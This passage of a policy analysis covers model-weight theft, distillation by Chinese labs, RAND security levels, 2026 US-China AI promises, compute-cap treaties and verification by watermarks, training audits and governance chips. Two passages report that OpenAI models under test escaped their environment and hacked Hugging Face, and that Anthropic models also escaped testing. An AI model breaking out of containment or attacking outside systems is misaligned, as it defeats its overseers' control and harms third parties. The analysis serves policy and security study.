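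The scale of distillation is slightly better evidence about whether the companies had stolen weights. A laboratory that had Claude's weights would have less need to run thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers, which suggests that the accused companies did not have the weights, at least when the campaigns began. This is weak evidence about the Chinese state, which could steal weights without sharing them with the companies.

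### How well laboratories guard their weights

The usual terms for discussing the theft of model weights come from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
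|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

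In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so. It recommended steps they could take immediately, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and inviting outsiders to test the defences.

Developers have since adopted many of these ideas. In May 2025 Anthropic put a stricter security standard into effect for its strongest model. Its more than 100 controls include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminals and most other attackers, but explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state operations. Google DeepMind tied its safety framework to RAND's levels. OpenAI tightened staff access to its secrets in 2025, partly out of concern about foreign spies,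 the Financial Times reported. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in early 2026, it said no company could reach RAND's level 5 alone.

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can hardly check them in public without revealing information useful to a thief. No developer publicly claims it could stop a determined operation by a major state.

In a July 2026 accident, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another AI company, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The company was Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and that OpenAI said days later that its own models were responsible. They report that Anthropic models also escaped internal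 testing.

These were attacks by models rather than thefts of models, but they are relevant because a test environment is meant to stop unapproved traffic from leaving a laboratory's network, and weights sit behind similar barriers. A laboratory whose own experiments can get out unnoticed for a time may also have trouble noticing someone taking out a file. This is only an inference, since companies usually guard weights more closely than they guard tests.

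The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered officials to help companies guard their models, but how much practical help companies have received is not public.

### Help, and the limits of punishment

Weak security looks like the capacity problem that the managerial account describes, except that the party lacking capacity is the victim. Chayes and Chayes wanted to help the state that was failing to comply. Helping the victim does not depend on the thief's goodwill, and the help can extend to smaller developers and to companies in friendly countries, which may hold strong models without a large security budget. The measures are mostly well understood. For example, an agency that knows which methods a foreign service is using can warn a company, much as the US government now promises to do about distillers.

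Theft of model weights is the hardest case for deterrence by punishment. In the earlier worked example, deterring a violation with a fading gain required a chance of detection of at least about 0.30, and the chance of detecting a careful theft of weights may well be lower. A heavier penalty could make up for this, but a very heavy one is hard to believe in after 2018, when Washington withheld sanctions that would have disturbed a trade negotiation. Charges also tend to come late. The APT10 indictment followed about twelve years of alleged hacking, by which time any stolen AI model would long have been obsolete.

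Foreign inspectors could do little about a stolen model in use. Holding a three-terabyte model in memory takes about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, or five ordinary servers. Scher writes that no known method could reliably find every cluster of eight such chips in the world, and finding five servers inside an intelligence service would not be much easier. His catalogue of measures includes preventing the spread of models that can do AI research, but he notes that this is not verification in the usual sense.

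Insiders offer a better chance of detecting theft. Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families, and rewards modelled on an American financial regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors. A company that benefited from stolen weights would need engineers to install and run the model, and they could become informants.

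### Denying access instead

If punishment is so weak, the owner has to rely mostly on keeping thieves out. This kind of denial needs no treaty and no proof of who the attacker was, and it works equally against a Chinese intelligence service, a criminal gang and a disgruntled employee.

Good security also helps whoever threatens to punish theft, because the threat depends on detection and security makes theft easier to detect. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is a simple example. If the systems that hold a three-terabyte file let out no more than one gigabyte an hour, copying the whole file would take about four months, during which someone might notice.

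Guarding model weights against theft makes a laboratory's daily work harder, however. Researchers work more slowly when they need a colleague's approval to touch a model, and a company that sells answers worldwide has to keep copies in many data centres, some of them abroad and owned by others. Competitors that spend less on security can move faster. If one careless laboratory loses a model about as good as everyone else's, the thief gets frontier capabilities however well the other companies protect their own. The export-control club has the same problem when one member sells what the others refuse to.

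How much protection a model needs depends on what a rival would gain by stealing it. The best published model is perhaps three months behind the closed ones, so stealing a model already on sale would gain a rival only a little time, along with the freedom to remove its safeguards and study it for weaknesses. Stealing an unreleased model would gain it more, and laboratories test such models internally before anyone outside knows what they can do. It makes sense to protect unreleased models most heavily, and they are easier to protect because fewer people and data centres need copies.

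Security measures that prevent theft can replace enforcement against criminals, and probably against routine state hacking, if companies pay for them. They cannot yet do so when the weights are a top priority for a major intelligence service, which is when help from American agencies would matter most. But the more closely a laboratory works with the NSA or the Pentagon, the easier it is for Beijing to treat its models as military secrets, and the pledge Obama and Xi made did not cover spying on military secrets.

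## AI agreements between the United States and China, made and proposed

The United States and China made each other several promises about AI in 2026, but the published accounts of them do not mention copying models. Researchers have drafted much more demanding agreements, which would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and send inspectors into data centres to check. These proposals could slow a race to build stronger models, but they would do less to stop people copying existing ones.

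### What the two governments agreed in 2026

A few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

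The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China (2026) lists two AI arrangements from the summit in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*: a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet described the same arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

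Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

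The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention guardrails or a military pledge. The evidence for the guardrails and the pledge therefore comes from what American officials told reporters.

| Promise | Who has confirmed it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Any duty beyond exchanging views |
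| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump, in an interview | Any definition |
| Human role in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | How either side would carry it out or check it |

Neither the Chinese list nor Berkowitz's account of the American fact sheet mentions distillation, model weights or keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. The offer Chinese officials made in Chengdu in July to act against outright theft is also missing. The closest wording comes from China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase is so broad that it could cover almost any harmful use of AI, including a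 criminal gang's use of a stolen model.

Trump does not want much more than this. Before the September talks he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference between these two accounts matters a little, because a president who objects only to global bodies could still make a strict bargain with China alone.

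### Why these promises will probably last

The 2026 promises require little that the two governments would not have done anyway. Few generals want a machine they do not control to run a war, and a 2012 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

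On the enforcement account, both governments will keep these promises because neither gains anything by breaking them. On the managerial account, which is more hopeful, they will keep them because officials who meet regularly learn what the other side means and know whom to call for an explanation before assuming the worst. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit for arrangements like these, although it produced no major breakthrough.

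The incident channel could become more demanding once the two governments have to use it. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a truthful call to Beijing would have meant admitting a serious failure at a leading American laboratory. Either government could keep quiet about such an incident without breaking any published commitment. Earlier hotlines have failed when they were needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

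### A treaty to stop the race

The most detailed of the deeper proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They define superintelligence as AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and they fear that humans could not control it. They want governments to halt progress towards it until development is safe, while people continue to use today's AI.

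A coalition led by the United States and China would carry out the halt. Its main rules concern computing power, because inspectors can count chips:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a hundredth of the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring.
- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared site, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing.
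- Members must ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check.

The 16-chip limit follows from the limit on training. At the speeds implied by the American threshold, 16 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the coalition could ignore smaller groups of chips.

If any country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it belonged to the coalition, members could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A technical body would collect the evidence, but the members would impose the penalties, much as they have under the nuclear treaty.

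Such a treaty would be about as deep as an agreement can be, since it would require the two leading countries to give up the technology they compete over most. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Leaving would also be easy. Inspected chips stay where they are when a government expels the inspectors, as North Korea did. A country with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in under four weeks. If the treaty copied the three months' notice in the nuclear treaty, a government could prepare during the notice period and have a forbidden model less than a month after leaving. Other members would have to decide within weeks whether to bomb a country that had followed the exit procedure. A longer notice period would help honest governments plan but would not restrain a determined one. Spreading the chips among several countries would work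 better, because no member could then resume training alone, but neither the United States nor China is likely to keep its best chips abroad.

The treaty would incidentally prohibit running some stolen models. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs about 40 H100s to run, so a thief who ran it outside a declared site would break the 16-chip rule. But a model a third of that size would fit on 13 H100s, which is under the limit.

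Distillation would mostly escape the restrictions. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a copier trains a student model with 100 billion parameters once on 32 billion tokens, roughly the size of the haul that Anthropic reported in February. That takes about 2 × 10²² operations, a fiftieth of the forbidden amount. The copier would have to report the run, but 16 chips could finish it in about a month, and inspectors would not monitor them.

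### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, is more optimistic about large projects. It describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to defeat several of them at once. Baker and colleagues add that many of the devices either do not yet exist or have not been tested against a serious attacker.

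Yonadav Shavit explained in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) how inspectors could check a training run without watching it. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it held. Later the developer would hand over a full record of the training, including the data and the weights at regular intervals. The inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on their own machines and check whether they got the same weights and whether the fingerprints matched.

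In a dispute over copying, this method is most useful for clearing an innocent developer. A company that had trained its own model could show how the weights developed from random numbers, which a thief could not do without a comparable training run. However, the company would need to have kept records from the start and would have to reveal its methods to the inspectors. The method would not help an outsider prove that an uncooperative company was guilty.

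The training record would contain the text the model learned from, but that text does not identify its author. Watermarks could partly solve this. A developer can use a secret key to sort the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, re-sorting it for each new word, and make its model slightly more likely to choose the favoured ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured words and find more than chance would produce.

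In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a trace of the watermark. They could detect it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. The test works because the watermark slightly favours certain words, and this bias adds up over many words. If the favoured words make up half the vocabulary, an ordinary model uses about 50,000 of them in 100,000 words, give or take 160. A student that used 51,000 would exceed the expected number by more than six times that margin, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries.

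Bessent said in July that the government was finding American watermarks in Chinese models. He may have been referring to something like this, though he did not explain. If so, the evidence is easier to share than account records, because a neutral laboratory could repeat the test with the key. The watermark would not show how the developer obtained the text, however. People post a great deal of AI-written text online, and a developer that collected it from the web would pick up some of the watermark honestly. A developer copying a model can also have another model reword the answers, which weakens the watermark.

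| Claim to check | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A country's big data centres keep to a training limit | Chip records, attached monitors, informants | Small or hidden groups of chips |
| A developer trained its own model | Repeating random parts of the training | Needs the developer's cooperation and full records |
| A model learned from a rival's answers | Looking for traces of a watermark | Rewording, and marked text already on the web |
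| Nobody holds a stolen copy of a model | None | A copy can sit unused on a hard drive |

Methods are even harder to contain than weights, because they can fit into a short paper or an engineer's memory. The checks on AI research in Scher's 2026 catalogue therefore depend heavily on people who are willing to talk.

### Chips that refuse

If chips could not run forbidden programs, there would be less need to accuse, judge and punish violators. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, describes a modest version, in which a chip performs a set amount of work and then stops until it receives a new licence. A smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out.

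James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A second processor, placed beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing, would monitor the chip's work and enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on training. Its design would be public so that Chinese and American engineers could both check it for hidden functions, and the parties could update the rules later. Such a chip would remove the gain from cheating, so the size of the punishment would matter less.

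Enforcement through chips would do little against distillation, because training on text bought from another model looks the same on a chip as any other training. It would work better against stolen weights. A developer could encrypt its weights so that only particular chips can unlock them, and a thief who copied the file without the keys could not use it. This needs no treaty, and Nvidia's H100 already has features for protecting a model while it runs. A treaty could go further and require all new chips to run only models approved by their owners. But someone would have to keep the list of approved models and settle disputes over it, so the treaty would still need the international body that the chips were meant to replace. The rule would also burden everyone who adapts open-weight models, including the many governments that have no other way to get AI.

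Supply is another obstacle, because the advanced chips already in use lack these controls and will work for years. They include several hundred thousand that smugglers have probably taken to China. Huawei would have to build the same controls into its own chips. Suspicion is also high. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A public design that both countries manufactured might overcome the suspicion, but it would take years to build and test.

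### The trust argument

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think governments need much less punishment than the enforcement account suggests. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they start from two assumptions that people often use to justify a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, they argue, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of what it builds, and a government that kept control would have enough power to threaten its own democracy. They conclude that winning the race is worse than nobody racing.

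That would change the structure of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma that Downs and colleagues used, each side does best by cheating while the other complies. In what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side does best when both comply, and cheats only because it fears that the other will. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
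| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The payoff of 2 for racing alone could be a prize of 10 minus an 8 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If being left behind is much worse, say −9 instead of 0, it needs to be about 83 percent sure that its rival will hold back. Inspections that raise this confidence can then keep both governments from racing without any penalty, because the danger of the race deters them.

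Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a related fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that rivals would sabotage any country close to dominating the world through AI, and that fear of this would hold each country back.

Both arguments depend on governments seeing the danger in the same way. A leader who put the chance of disaster at 3 percent instead of 8 would value racing alone at 7, and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Sedensky, Trump has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that this would help China catch up. His resistance and his promise of "minimum guardrails" are both consistent with thinking the race is worth winning, or with wanting restraint but not trusting Beijing.

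The argument hardly applies to ordinary copying. Suppose a laboratory would gain 3 units by copying a rival's commercial model and lose 100 in a disaster. Fear of the disaster would deter it only if copying raised the chance of one by more than 3 percentage points, and nobody thinks that buying Claude's answers through a reseller raises the risk of war that much. Trust would not help either. A Chinese laboratory gains from distilling an American model whether or not American laboratories distil Chinese ones, and since the American models are stronger, an American promise not to copy is worth little to Beijing in return.

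The argument fits two kinds of copying more closely. If one government stole an unreleased model near the level that Katzke and Futerman fear, the theft would be a move in the race, and the victim might react as violently as they predict. The other kind is copying by criminals. Models that would let a small group launch a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon endanger both governments, whoever trained them, so each would gain if the other kept criminals from getting them. Wang Yi's phrase about misuse could be developed into a promise to do that, and the incident channel would be a natural place to report a leak. Beijing would then have to decide when a Chinese model was too dangerous to publish, and Washington would have to accept the same limit on American developers.
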